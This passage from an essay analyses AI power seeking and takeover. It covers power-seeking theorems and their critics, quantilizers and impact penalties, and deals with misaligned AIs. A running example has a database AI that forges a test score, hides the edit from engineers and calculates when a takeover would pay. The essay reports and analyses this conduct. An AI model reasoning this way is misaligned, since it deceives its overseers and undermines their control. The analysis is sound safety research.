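Turner tested the method in small grid worlds and then in more complex environments based on Conway's Game of Life, a simulation in which simple rules produce elaborate patterns. The method made agents more cautious even when the other tasks were random and unrelated to what the designers cared about. This is encouraging because designers would not have to list everything worth protecting. But these are toy environments, and Turner does not claim to have found a method that reliably prevents AIs from seeking power.

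Setting *λ* would be difficult. Suppose that the database AI's average ability to do the other tasks is 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, and that a takeover would raise it to 0.9. The penalty is then 0.7 × *λ*. For the AI with the one-year horizon, even a takeover certain to succeed would add only 0.049 good years, so *λ* = 0.1 is enough to deter it. For the AI that cares about the whole century, the gain is 76.2 years, and *λ* would have to be about 109. At that setting, an ordinary task that changed its abilities by 0.01 would carry a penalty greater than the value of one good year, and the AI might refuse to do any work.

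The penalty could also encourage the AI to hide its edit. If people noticed the forged entry and switched the AI off, it would lose its ability to do every other task, which the penalty counts as a large change. Because the penalty measures only the AI's own abilities, the AI might also set up a separate program to guard the entry. That program could become very powerful while the AI's own abilities stayed much the same.

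### Quantilization

An AI could also do less harm by not always looking for the best plan. But an AI told to accept any plan that is good enough could still build a ruthless maximiser to do the work, since that plan may well be good enough. *New paper* (2015), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes a more careful rule by Jessica Taylor, who worked there at the time. An AI that follows this rule, called a quantilizer, starts from a base distribution, such as the plans that people would make and how often they would make them. It ranks these plans by how well they serve its goal, keeps the top 10%, for example, and picks one at random in proportion to how often people would choose it.

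In a hypothetical case, a person is equally likely to propose any of 10,000 plans for getting the entry to read 1. Most involve improving the model or asking for another test. One is a takeover, which the AI ranks highest. The takeover is assigned one million units of harm, and every other plan zero.

| How the AI chooses | Chance of a takeover | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|
| Copies a random person | 1 in 10,000 | 100 |
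| Picks from the top 10% | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Picks from the top 1% | 1 in 100 | 10,000 |
| Picks the best plan | Certain | 1,000,000 |

Keeping only the top tenth makes each remaining plan ten times as likely as before, so the expected harm is at most ten times what it would be if the AI copied people. This limit holds even if the designers have badly misdescribed the goal. Taylor also proved that no other rule with the same guarantee does better at achieving the goal.

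The guarantee weakens when an AI makes many decisions in a row. Suppose a takeover consists of five steps, each of which a person would take one time in a hundred. If the choices are independent, the person would take all five once in ten billion attempts. If every step ranks in the top tenth when the quantilizer reaches it, the quantilizer takes each step one time in ten and all five once in 100,000 attempts, so a tenfold increase at each step becomes a 100,000-fold increase overall. Choosing the whole plan at the start would restore the original limit, but then the AI couldn't choose again when something unexpected happened.

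A quantilizer's safety also depends on its base distribution. If 20% of the plans in it are cheats, and cheats rank above all the others, an AI that picks from the top 10% always cheats. The behaviour of the July agents would make a poor base distribution. Taylor's argument that a quantilizer would rarely hand its work to a maximiser is also weaker now. It assumes that people rarely do so, but by 2026 it had become quite normal to give a difficult job to a powerful AI agent.

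Nobody has a settled method for training a quantilizer, either. Replying to a reader of *Risk-Averse AIs*, Forethought's 2026 proposal for making AIs more cautious, one co-author called this "an open problem". *Risk-Averse AIs* suggests training AIs so that each additional unit of resources matters less to them than the last. Applying a similar approach to good years in the database would help. If we treat 18.9 and 95.1 good years as the certain results of a quiet edit and a successful takeover, an AI that valued the square root of the number of good years would need a 45% chance of success to prefer a takeover, instead of 20%. The paper accepts that its method would not restrain an AI that was almost certain to win.

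## What the theorems about power seeking prove

The calculations so far are for an AI known to want one particular entry to read 1. In practice, people may not know what an advanced AI wants. They could still predict some of its behaviour if instrumental convergence holds, and several researchers have tried to prove mathematically that it does. Most later work builds on or criticises the attempt in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019).

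### States, actions and rewards

The theorems use a model in which the world is a finite set of states. In each state the agent chooses an action, which leads to another state, either with certainty or with fixed probabilities. A reward function assigns a number to every state. The agent adds up the rewards of the states it passes through, multiplying each reward by a discount factor *γ* for every step it has to wait. If *γ* is close to 0, rewards beyond the next state count for little, and if *γ* is close to 1, distant rewards count almost as much as immediate ones. An optimal policy is a way of choosing actions that makes the discounted total as high as possible.

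Unlike the reward in training, the reward function here plays the part of the agent's goal, because the agent maximises it by definition.

Turner and colleagues define the power of a state as an agent's average ability to achieve goals from there. To calculate it, we draw a reward function at random, work out the best total that an agent could get starting from the state, and subtract the reward of the state itself, since the agent is already there. We then average over many reward functions:

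power of *s* = (1 − *γ*)/*γ* × average of [*V*(*s*) − *R*(*s*)].

*R*(*s*) is the reward of the state, and *V*(*s*) is the highest total reward the agent can get from that state. The factor in front converts the total into a reward per step, which stays finite for a very far-sighted agent.

### Four final states

Suppose an AI has two actions. "Stop" leads to a state called Off, where the AI stays forever. "Continue" leads to a junction, from which the AI can go to A, B or C and stay there forever. The AI is so far-sighted that only the final state matters to it.

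If we draw the four rewards independently from the same continuous distribution, ties have probability zero, and each state is equally likely to have the highest reward. Continue is the better action whenever A, B or C has the highest reward, which happens with probability 3/4. The junction also has more power than Off. If the rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the highest of *n* draws is *n*/(*n* + 1) on average, which gives 1/2 for Off (*n* = 1) and 3/4 for the junction (*n* = 3).

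This result depends on how we draw the rewards. To avoid choosing a distribution, Turner and colleagues compare each reward function with its own rearrangements. For example, we can assign the rewards 1, 2, 3 and 4 to the four states in 24 ways. Off gets the 4 in six of them, and A, B or C gets it in the other 18. In the theorem, "most reward functions" means that for every reward function, at least as many of its rearrangements favour Continue as favour Stop.

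A symmetry condition guarantees this count. Swapping the names of some states must turn everything the agent could do after Stop into something it could do after Continue. Here we can swap Off and A. Whenever Stop is the better action, exchanging the rewards of Off and A makes Continue better. No two reward assignments turn into the same one, so Continue is better under at least as many assignments as Stop. Since we could also swap Off with B or C, Continue is better under three times as many.

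Turner and colleagues apply this to shutdown, which models often represent as a state the agent can never leave. If an agent maximises its long-run average reward and could settle in many other states by staying on, most reward functions make it avoid shutdown. In Pac-Man, for example, the game ends in one fixed position when a ghost catches the player, whereas a living player can still reach thousands of others. Most reward functions on the game's states therefore favour staying alive, though few of them resemble the game's usual score.

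Having more power is not always better, even within the model. In one of the paper's examples, going north keeps three final states within reach and gives a power of 3/4, while going north-east keeps only two of them and gives a power of 2/3. Yet north-east is the better choice for two-thirds of randomly drawn reward functions, because north is a detour for an agent that wants either of those two states. The horizon also matters, because an agent with *γ* = 0 looks only at the next state and is equally likely to prefer either of two next states whose rewards come from the same distribution.

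### When only the entry counts

In the database story, the AI's reward depends only on the stored value, so any two states of the world with the same value get the same reward. To see how this changes the four-state example, we can draw one random reward for each value instead of one for each state.

| Entry in Off | Entry in A, B and C | Continue is strictly better | The actions tie | Stop is strictly better |
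|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.71 | 1, 0.5 and 0 | 3/4 | 0 | 1/4 |
| 0.71 | 0.71, 0.71 and 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 0.71 | 1, 1 and 1 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 1, 1 and 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The original 3/4 returns only if all four states have different values. When A, B and C all have a 1, they count as a single option, and Continue no longer has an advantage. In the last row, the AI has already made its edit and nobody will ever reverse it, so the AI has no reason to mind being switched off.

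The theorem remains true in all these cases, but it counts goals that have nothing to do with the entry. If an AI wants the entry to be 1, and only C has a 1, its reward is 1 in C and 0 in the other three states. The reward of 1 could be assigned to any of the four states, which gives four arrangements, and three of them favour Continue. One of those three gives a reward in A but not in B, although the entry is 0.71 in both. An AI with that goal must care about some difference between A and B other than the entry. We can therefore infer little from the three-to-one majority about AIs that care only about the entry.

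If the database has a 1 in every state, all the rewards are equal, so there is only one way to arrange them, and it favours neither action. Turner and colleagues count only strict preferences, which gives each action a count of zero and satisfies "at least as many". The theorem therefore holds for this AI without implying that it has any motive to stay on.

Such ties are easy to break. If stopping raised the chance that somebody would restore the 0.71 by even one in a million, an AI that wanted only a 1 would prefer to continue. But its motive would then be the danger to the entry, which the hundred-year example measures, not the number of states it could reach.

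### From keeping options open to catastrophe

The philosopher Thorstad (2026) argues in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that theorems like this fall well short of supporting the conclusions people draw from them. Thorstad distinguishes three claims: that power would help agents with a wide range of goals, that a wide range of agents would pursue power, and that they would pursue it so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently and catastrophically lose control. Money would help Thorstad with many goals, but it does not follow that Thorstad, whose other concerns include other people and the rule of law, would rob a bank, even if sure of getting away with it. Similarly, very few people who want money also want to rule the world.

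This example doesn't apply to the AI in the database story, which has no other values to restrain it. It does apply to most AIs that people are likely to build, since they would presumably have several goals, some of which would conflict with a takeover. Even the database AI has to consider its chance of failure. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow points out that being a billionaire might help with many goals, but trying to become one might take more time than the money is worth.

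Thorstad then asks how the theorem could support the claim about catastrophe. In the model, power is the ability to achieve goals, whatever they are. An agent that wants to save whales gains power by becoming better able to save them, which need not take anything away from people. An agent that tends to avoid shutdown might do so by persuading its developers that it is useful. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that far-sighted agents would accumulate resources at other agents' expense, and they acknowledge that they do not yet understand when power seeking would disempower others. Thorstad is clearly right on this point, since the proofs do not model people.

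An older model, from a 2015 paper by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares, does include resources. It divides the universe into regions. An agent can move resources between regions, and it values what happens in some of them. Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove that an agent indifferent to a region will use up that region's resources whenever this lets it achieve more elsewhere. An agent that cares about the region will still do so if the gain elsewhere is large enough. In *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad (2024) finds this true but unsurprising, and compares it with grinding coffee beans every morning without concern for their welfare. Thorstad also notes that the designers in this model set how much the agent cares about each region. If they gave the region where people live a high value, the agent would bring resources into it.

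The database AI is indifferent to what happens in almost every region of the universe. But the theorem predicts that it will take resources from those regions only if they help it achieve its goal, and they no longer help once the database entry is secure. The result therefore applies much better to a paperclip maximiser than to an AI with a bounded goal.

### Dreamland

One of Thorstad's objections is to the counting itself. Suppose we replace the single shutdown state with a large network of states called Dreamland. An agent that enters can move freely between these states but can never leave, and it can only do something harmless there, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour entering it. If ten dream states replace Off, and A, B and C stay as before, a random reward function favours Dreamland with probability 10/13, or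 about 77%.

Someone who trusts the counting argument could accept this conclusion, but then developers could easily make AI safe by building a Dreamland. The more natural response is that a sensible agent would value all the ways of counting sheep about equally, because they differ so little. Thorstad sympathises with this response, but it undermines the original argument, because we can no longer predict what the agent will prefer by counting states.

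The database AI is an extreme example of such an agent. If all the dream states leave the entry at 1, it values them exactly as much as a single Off state. How we describe the states can also remove the tendency. If the state of a chatbot's world is the complete text of a conversation that never ends, every message leaves the same number of possible continuations, so no message keeps more options open.

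A defender of the theorem could say that we should count only differences that agents are likely to care about. Companies train AIs to do things in the outside world, and an AI that is switched off, or dreaming, can bring about far fewer outcomes there. This seems a reasonable argument for expecting many AIs to avoid shutdown. But it assumes something about what AIs will want, and the theorem was appealing because it seemed not to.

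### Gallow's three biases

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow grants the assumption that goals are random and asks how much follows from it. He imagines a superintelligence called Sia and assigns a number to every complete way the world could turn out, for how much Sia would like it. These numbers are random and independent of one another. Each has the same average and is as likely to be above it as below it by any given amount.

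In a single choice between any two actions, Sia is equally likely to prefer either, even if one is to take over the world and the other is to go on calculating decimals of pi. With more options, Gallow finds a bias towards actions that leave less to chance. If an action could lead to many different worlds, its expected value is an average over all of them, so it is rarely very high or very low. An action with a predictable result is more likely to be the best option, and also more likely to be the worst. The effect can be small. In one of Gallow's examples, Sia chooses the most predictable of three actions with a probability of about 38%, and the other two with probabilities of about 33% and 29%.

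Sia is also biased towards keeping her current desires. Suppose that she can either keep them and then choose between *a* and *b*, or change them in a way that will make her choose *a*. Keeping them lets her choose the better of two outcomes by her present standards, rather than leaving her with only one. If the values she assigns to the outcomes are drawn independently from the same distribution, keeping her desires is better two times out of three. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, dispute the more general claim that being rational about means requires an agent to preserve its goals.

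The bias that remains in Gallow's analysis is the one in the four-state example. Each day, Sia can take that day's prize and end the game, or wait for the next. If there are four prizes, the best is equally likely to come on any day, so the probability that she should wait on the first day is 3/4. Gallow and Turner therefore agree on this result and differ mainly in how they interpret it.

Gallow argues that a bias towards having more choices is not a bias towards survival or resources. Suppose Sia can either take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette, which kills her one time in six but otherwise lets her choose again. Other things being equal, the bias favours roulette, because more possible plans begin with it. Getting rid of humanity might also leave her with fewer choices, since people create many of the decisions an agent faces. The biases can also conflict. When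 a reader asked about a case where the action that led to more choices was also less predictable, Gallow had no idea which bias would be stronger.

These results show that random goals alone give only weak support to the idea that catastrophe is the default. They are less reassuring about AIs whose goals have some structure. Gallow draws the value of each world independently, so Sia might love a world with a million paperclips and hate one with a million and one. An agent that just likes paperclips values similar worlds similarly, so the same steel and electricity would help it reach many worlds that it likes. Assuming independence therefore removes much of what makes resources useful for an ordinary goal. Gallow accepts that the choice of distribution is the natural thing to object to, and asks critics to propose a better one.

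The database AI's goal has even more structure, because it gives the same value to every world with the same entry. Gallow calls this a "small world" decision and thinks that real agents rarely face one, since they might also care about how they spend their time. In such a decision, the preference for leaving less to chance can become a strict rule, because no gamble could be better than an action that would make the entry 1 for certain.

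### Goals do not come from a lottery

Training does not choose a goal by shuffling rewards among states. Thorstad illustrates this with a choice between helping an old lady across the street, which Thorstad values at 1, and robbing her, which Thorstad values at −100. Swapping the numbers gives a person who likes robbery and dislikes helping. If we add blackmail and murder to the options, most rearrangements favour a crime. But this doesn't make Thorstad more likely to commit one, because Thorstad's upbringing did not pick among the rearrangements at random.

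The same is true in the four-state example. Suppose that developers train many AIs to accept shutdown, and that Off has the highest reward for 90% of them. Continue is then better for only 10%, even though it is better in 18 of the 24 arrangements. If training instead produced AIs so persistent that Off had the highest reward for only 1%, Continue would be better for 99%. The theorem is true in both cases, so we can't use it to work out which one we are in.

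Turner and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. They noted that some rearrangements might be much more likely than others, and that designers usually try to specify a good reward function. They also cautioned that trained agents are rarely optimal and that the results do not prove that superintelligent AI will seek power. Turner went further in a May 2022 dissertation, predicting that most possible formal objectives would give a highly intelligent AI an incentive to take over the world. Turner also estimated that, unless the field changed course, there was about a 70% chance that AI with the wrong goals would wipe out humanity within fifty years.

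Turner and Tadepalli's *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* drops the requirement that agents be optimal. Its results cover any decision-making method that people could redirect towards different outcomes by changing a setting. If more outcomes require power than don't, most settings produce an agent that seeks it. Many training methods can be redirected in this way. But developers don't choose evenly from all the possible settings. When a company trains a coding model, for example, it rewards working programs rather than crashes or deleted files.

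Also in 2022, Turner went further and argued that reward is not what trained agents optimise. If that is right, a result about most reward functions is not a result about what most trained agents want, which rules out the easiest way to apply the theorem. Turner has since concluded that we can learn something interesting from the theorems about the goals an agent represents internally and uses to plan, but not about optimal policies for a reward function. Turner described ignoring an early warning on this point as a serious error.

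Thorstad is also optimistic about the goals that training does produce, but this part of the case is weaker. Thorstad asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, whether it would give everyone tumours in order to cure cancer faster, and it refused for sensible moral reasons. The answer shows that the model understood the moral problem, but it is much weaker evidence about what a model would do as an agent. The model in Anthropic's 2025 experiments behaved well in conversation but not in agentic work. In June 2026, a month before the attack on Hugging Face, Thorstad also wrote that no known case of misgeneralised goals came close to what the argument for catastrophe requires. The attack was very far from a takeover, but it was much more serious than the examples of game-playing agents that Thorstad had discussed.

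Training doesn't draw goals at random, which is a good reason not to infer a probability of takeover from the theorem. But this isn't evidence that AIs will be safe, because developers select for persistence and success at difficult tasks, and both might make an AI more inclined to seek power than a random goal would.

### Tarsney's account of power

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) tries to save what is right in the idea of convergence. It replaces Turner's states and rewards with decision trees, in which an agent's choices and chance events lead to one of a finite number of outcomes. At any point in the tree, the agent has a set of "lotteries", which are the different probabilities of the outcomes that its later choices could produce. An agent has more power when it can bring about a wider range of lotteries.

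Tarsney's random agent maximises expected utility and isn't indifferent between all outcomes. Every assignment of utilities is possible, and swapping utilities between outcomes never makes an assignment more or less likely. The agent picks at random between equally good options. Tarsney considers four ways position X might give more power than position Y.

| X gives more power than Y if | How a random agent chooses |
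|---|---|
| X offers every lottery that Y offers, and more | X is more likely than Y |
| All of Y's lotteries lie strictly inside the range that X offers | X, almost certainly |
| X offers copies of all Y's lotteries, with some outcomes swapped, and more | X is at least as likely as Y |
| Copies of all Y's lotteries lie strictly inside the range that X offers | X is more likely than Y |

The first two rows differ because of ties, where an agent does equally well with or without control. In the hundred-year example, the 1 is far more likely to last the full century after a successful takeover than after a quiet edit. Suppose an agent can choose either position without sacrifice or risk, can always let the entry change, and cares only about whether the 1 lasts the century. A random agent has a 1/2 chance of wanting the 1 to last, in which case it chooses control. Otherwise it wants the entry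 to change, which it can ensure from either position, so it picks at random. Overall, it chooses control with probability 3/4. But only the agents that want the 1 to last would sacrifice anything or take any risk to gain control.

If Y's lotteries lie strictly inside X's range, X lets the agent do a little better whatever its goals are, so almost every random agent would accept at least a small risk to reach X. More money, energy or computing power might improve an agent's position in this way. Survival fits the definitions too, because an agent that is still running can usually do nothing and get whatever would have happened without it. So does information the agent can get without giving anything up, since it can always ignore what it learns. This helps explain why the AI that has finished its paperclips keeps recounting them when it gives up nothing by doing so.

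Real choices seldom satisfy these conditions, because taking one path usually closes off something another path would have allowed. Tarsney also proves that no complete ranking of positions by power could predict what random agents tend to prefer. To see why, suppose there are ten possible outcomes. Position X lets an agent rule out one outcome and leaves the other nine equally likely. Position Y lets it raise one outcome to a probability of 25%, with the other nine at about 8.3% each.

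An agent that hates one outcome and is equally happy with the other nine prefers X, where it can rule out the bad one. In Y it would have only about a 92% chance of a good result. An agent that wants only one outcome prefers Y, which gives it a 25% chance of getting it instead of 11%. Which position offers more power depends on whether the agent is easy or hard to please, so we can't tell without knowing something about its goal.

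The database AI wants different abilities before and after the edit. Before the edit, few likely futures have a 1 in the entry, and the AI wants to be able to bring one about. After a successful edit, most futures might keep the 1, and the AI wants only to prevent the few in which somebody restores the 0.71. A general ranking of positions by power would not reflect this change.

### Near-absolute power

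Tarsney thinks convergence may therefore predict little about AIs in a world like ours, where even the most powerful people can't control everything, and where seeking power is risky and rules out other things an agent might want, such as a quiet life. The prediction becomes much stronger if an AI has a good chance of absolute power, which Tarsney defines as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No position can be better for an agent that cares only about outcomes, whether it is easy or hard to please. Nobody could have absolute power in practice, but expected utility changes gradually, so a position that comes close would be almost as attractive.

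The case for convergence therefore depends on how capable AIs become and how many of them compete, which the theorems do not establish. Tarsney does not argue that AIs will have random goals, or that aligning them will be hard. He also sets aside agents that dislike power-seeking in itself, and does not calculate how often a random agent would accept a poor chance of success and severe consequences if it failed. But he points out that exact probabilities may not matter much for safety, because even a 50% chance that the first superintelligent AI would seek power would be alarming. For the same reason, Gallow's finding that Sia is no more likely than not to prefer a takeover to a single alternative is not very reassuring.

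An AI can gain power without people losing any. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who all like the same toppings, and who would each give way if anyone suggested something else. Each of them has absolute power over the pizza. People come into conflict over power when they want different things and won't give way. Engineers who insist on accurate records are in conflict with an AI that wants a false one, but only over that record. If they didn't mind what an old entry contained, the AI could have complete power over it without taking anything from them.

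Tarsney allows two exceptions even when near-absolute power is within reach. An agent may find the drawbacks of getting it too great, or its prospects may already be very good without it. For instance, if the AI in the hundred-year example can always write the 1 again after a correction, controlling the world would keep the 1 in the database for only about six more weeks over the century.

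## When a cheaper route beats takeover

An AI that can get nearly everything it wants without controlling the world has little reason to take it over. Patel made this point in an August 2026 question to Greenblatt about an imagined future model, GPT-9, that has to design the next great iPhone and instead hacks OpenAI for a high score. Patel asked why the model would then scheme about something like the values of the next generation of models.

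### Greenblatt's replies

Greenblatt answered on the Dwarkesh Podcast that the hack might not stay easy. If models kept breaking in to change their scores, OpenAI would make its servers much harder to break into.

In the hundred-year example, suppose that better security lets only one in ten attempts to edit the entry succeed, and that a failed attempt gets the AI shut down. Trying a quiet edit is then worth about 1.9 good years instead of 18.9, and a takeover looks worthwhile with a 2% chance of success instead of 20%. But this assumes that better security does nothing to prevent a takeover. If taking over also starts with getting through those defences, both plans become ten times less likely to work, and the choice between them stays the same. Stronger defences make takeover more attractive only if the AI can get around them, for example by gaining power over the people who run the servers.

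Training could also make things worse. Greenblatt fears that if developers penalise each kind of break-in they discover, they will select for models that pursue longer-term plans. Christiano had a similar worry. An AI that tries only to control its own computer for thirty seconds gives developers excellent evidence that something is wrong, but training it to stop may teach it that anything it tries has to be big.

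Suppose that, of 1,000 versions of a model that training might produce, 900 would take an easy hack, 99 are honest and one is waiting for a chance to take over. If developers rule out every version that hacks, the chance of getting the one that is waiting rises from 0.1% to 1%, and the chance of getting an honest one rises from about 10% to 99%. Ruling out the hackers might still be a mistake, because a takeover is so much worse than a forged score. Real training also adjusts a model gradually, and might turn a careless hacker into a patient one. But no developer has ever rewarded a successful takeover, so training could produce this kind of patience only indirectly.

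The AI might instead have a broader goal than the score, such as making better iPhones, and be willing to take over the world for it. Developers can't yet reliably tell what goals a model has, so this possibility is a good reason to worry about AI in general, but it doesn't answer Patel's question about an AI whose only goal is the score.

Greenblatt's remaining argument does apply to that AI. If taking over the world were easy enough, the AI might change its score and take over as well, because control would leave it better placed to deal with whatever happened next. If takeover were easier still, it might even be more reliable than a break-in. How easy it would have to be depends on the AI. One that can rewrite its 1 after every correction would attempt a takeover only if it were nearly certain to succeed, but one that has only one chance to edit the entry would accept much worse odds.

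### What makes a takeover rational

In *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2024) describes the conditions that would have to hold for a takeover attempt to make sense from the AI's point of view. The AI has to make plans, act on them, and stick to a plan long enough to carry it out. Takeover has to be among the plans it considers. A person fetching coffee never thinks of conquering the world to make sure they get it, and would reject the idea immediately if it came up. The AI also has to care about some outcome in the world, far enough into the future that it would have time to complete a takeover and then use the power.

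The thought experiment simply assumes all of this. Whether the AI should then make the attempt depends on five things:

- how good its best option is without a takeover
- how much it would value the world after a successful one
- how much it dislikes what it would have to do along the way
- how likely it is to succeed
- how bad failure would be

Carlsmith later applied a similar framework to an employee who could steal from her company by hacking its payment system. If she likes her job, has qualms about theft and fears prison, she may decide not to steal even if she would probably get away with it.

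We can put this in the notation of the hundred-year example. Let *N* be the value of the best option without a takeover, *F* the value of a failed attempt, and *T* the value of a successful one, after subtracting whatever the AI dislikes about getting there. With a chance of success *q*, an attempt is worthwhile if *qT* + (1 − *q*)*F* is more than *N*, which means

*q* > (*N* − *F*) / (*T* − *F*).

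The original example had *N* = 18.9, *T* = 95.1 and *F* = 0, which gives 20%. The table changes one thing at a time.

| Change to the example | *N* | *T* | *F* | Chance of success needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.9 | 95.1 | 0 | 20% |
| A takeover would wreck many data centres, leaving 50 good years | 18.9 | 50 | 0 | 38% |
| The AI dislikes the necessary deception as much as losing 50 good years | 18.9 | 45.1 | 0 | 42% |
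| The AI dislikes failure as much as losing 50 good years | 18.9 | 95.1 | −50 | 47% |

With all three changes, an AI would never attempt a takeover, even if it were certain to succeed, because it would value a successful takeover less than a quiet edit. The last two rows describe an AI that also cares about things other than its entry. Carlsmith gives the example of someone who wants to make one paperclip and also to spend the next week with their family. This person wouldn't leave home for a month of hacking and construction just to be more certain that the paperclip gets made.

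According to Carlsmith, the classic arguments for expecting AI takeover largely leave out such trade-offs because they assume an AI that could take over very easily and in many different ways. The risk of failure then hardly affects the AI's decision. If it objects to lying, it can look for a route that involves no lying, or at least nothing it counts as lying. Once takeover is difficult, or possible in only a few ways, the details of what the AI wants matter again.

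Carlsmith finds it disturbingly plausible that the first superintelligent AI could take over easily if progress were very fast. But by the time it arrived, slightly weaker AIs would already have spent time strengthening computer security and looking for gaps in the monitoring, and some of them might be watching the new AI. How much they would help depends on whether they sided with humans or with the new AI.

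### A bargain over the entry

People could also try to raise *N*. They would lose very little by giving the AI in the database story what it wants, since hardly anybody will ever look at the old test score again. One reader of Carlsmith's essay doubted that raising *N* would work, and expected an AI with alien values to place almost no value on anything people would willingly offer it. That may be true of an AI that wants the whole universe for paperclips.

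Suppose that people agree to leave the entry at 1, and that this lowers the yearly chance of a permanent reversal from 5% to 0.5%. Some risk remains because managers change, databases fail and people break promises. The chance that the entry gets through a year is then 0.995, and the expected number of good years is

*E* = 0.995 × (1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰) / 0.005 ≈ 78.5.

A successful takeover would still give the AI 95.1 good years, but the AI would now be risking 78.5 to gain fewer than 17 more. It would need about an 82% chance of success to make the attempt worthwhile.

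An AI that was less likely to succeed at taking over would accept a worse deal. If it thought it had a 50% chance, an attempt would be worth about 47.6 good years, so it would prefer any agreement that kept the yearly danger below about 1.7%. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* is about AIs with no more than roughly a 1% chance of gaining significant control of the future. For an AI like that, a takeover attempt is worth less than one good year, and people mainly have to offer it something better than quietly editing the number.

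People might not even have to give up accurate records. They could keep the true score in a second database and leave a 1 in the first for the AI. This would work if the AI wanted that particular entry to hold a 1, but not if it wanted a 1 in whichever record people relied on.

Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* proposes something similar for AIs that want a high score. It compares this desire to hunger, which is compatible with being a good person but may lead someone to steal if they have no honest way to get food. The developers would promise to give the AI a reward of 1 after every task, with a small bonus for good work, unless they caught it undermining their control. If the AI wanted the reward to be used in an actual training update, they could run the update on a copy of the AI and never use that copy.

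To find out how much to pay, the developers would offer the AI real choices between a guaranteed payment and, for instance, a 99% chance of whatever cheap thing it wanted most. They would adjust the payment until the AI was roughly indifferent between the two. If it wanted nothing else, it would then have a reason to rebel only if its chance of success was greater than

0.99 × its confidence that the developers would keep paying.

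An AI that was 90% confident would need about an 89% chance of success.

The difficulty is finding out what an AI wants. When Redwood Research explained the plan to Claude Opus 4.6 and offered it a choice of rewards, such as a donation to charity, the model mostly denied having such preferences. The denial may have been accurate, or the model may have learned that developers disapprove of them.

Giving an AI the score it wants could also backfire if that desire was limiting the influence of a more dangerous one. Redwood Research considers an AI that is 90% interested in easily provided rewards and 10% interested in long-term power. Once it has its rewards, the interest in power has more influence over what it does, although it could still lose those rewards if people caught it seeking power. The AI in the database story has no second desire, so it is close to an ideal partner for this kind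 of deal.

### Whether either side could trust the deal

To propose a bargain, the AI would have to admit that it wants to falsify a record. People might then correct the record and retrain the AI. If *c* is the AI's confidence that people would keep their side, and it gets nothing if they don't, the bargain is worth 78.5 × *c* good years. This is better than a quiet edit only if *c* is above about 24%, so an AI that trusts people less than that would hide what it wants.

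| Confidence that people keep the deal | Value of the deal in good years | AI's best option without a takeover | Chance of success a takeover needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 78.5 | The deal | 82% |
| 75% | 58.8 | The deal | 62% |
| 50% | 39.2 | The deal | 41% |
| 20% | 15.7 | A quiet edit | 20% |

An AI would have good reason to distrust an offer of a deal. Developers control most of what a model sees and regularly test models in invented situations, so the offer might be another test. They could also change the AI's memory of whether they had kept earlier promises. No AI is a legal person, so it couldn't sue a company that broke its word, and the company might not exist in fifty years. People could set up a foundation whose trustees had a duty to protect the database entry, but the AI would then have to trust the trustees.

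In *Controlling the options AIs can pursue*, Carlsmith distinguishes making a promise to an AI true from giving the AI enough evidence that it is true. Carlsmith is fairly hopeful about the evidence, because a very capable AI should be good at working out whether people mean what they say. A promise is easier to keep if the reward comes soon. By that standard, a hundred-year promise about a database entry is unusually hard to keep, even though it takes few resources.

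People would also have reason to doubt the AI, which might accept the bargain and then attempt a takeover as soon as its chances improved. In the example, its incentive to do so weakens with time, because a later takeover protects the entry for fewer years before the century ends. If the entry is still at 1 after fifty years, a takeover is worth attempting only if its chance of success is above about 91%. With ten years left, the threshold is about 98%. Whether this is enough to keep the AI to the agreement depends on how quickly its abilities grow. An AI whose chance of success went from 10% to 95% in the first five years would have a strong incentive to break it.

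If a company rewards an AI for threatening it, other AIs may also have a reason to make threats. Carlsmith suggests rewarding only cooperative behaviour that people can verify, or promising a reward later, once people have better ways to tell which AIs cooperated. An AI would then get its 1 if it came forward before touching the database, but not if people caught it forging the entry.

*A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* treats credible promises as less of a problem than most earlier work does, but is less sure that there will be much to trade. It gives less than 80% odds that both sides will find a large and obvious range of acceptable deals. For an AI that only wants to change one database entry, the range is clearly wide. But people wouldn't know they were dealing with such an AI, and one that wanted something much bigger could pretend to want only its score.

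### Gradual progress and compromise

In a comment on Carlsmith's essay, Matthew Barnett argued that violent takeover would usually be a poor choice even for AIs that don't share our values. An AI that wants paperclips could sell its labour and buy a huge number of them. War is expensive, both people and other AIs would resist, and the loser might face severe penalties. By the same reasoning, the AI in the database story could earn enough to buy the company that owns the database, then set the entry to whatever it liked.

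Barnett also pointed out that making a takeover easier doesn't necessarily make it more attractive, because the alternatives may improve too. In Carlsmith's terms, *N* can rise along with *q*. A more capable AI is more likely to win a war, but it also earns more and negotiates better. If progress is gradual, AIs might do better for many years by trading with people than by fighting them.

This is a strong argument against the idea that an AI with strange goals would automatically attempt a takeover, but it depends on AIs being able to gain something lawfully. At present, an AI can't own property or keep its wages, and its developer can replace it at any time. Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* quotes the law professor Peter Salib: "If you have no cooperative options, it just leaves the uncooperative one." Barnett's AI would need legal rights that no current AI has,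 and people might have good reasons not to grant them.

Compromise could also end in a takeover. One reader gave Barnett the example of AIs legally building factories across the ocean floor until the waste heat boils the oceans. Barnett considered this violent in practice, but conceded that the argument didn't cover people peacefully handing control to AIs over time. If people couldn't take that control back, the handover would be a takeover even if nobody had broken a law.

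Even an AI that cared only about its database entry might keep acquiring control for a long time, one lawful purchase after another, if it was never quite sure the entry was safe.

### Getting caught early

A completely single-minded AI might also give itself away while people could still stop it. An AI that wants its entry to read 1 forever, and values every year equally, would gamble on a takeover with about a 2% chance of success. An AI with more to lose would wait for better odds, so the most single-minded AIs would tend to act first and fail most often. Developers would then retrain or discard them and learn what to look for in others.

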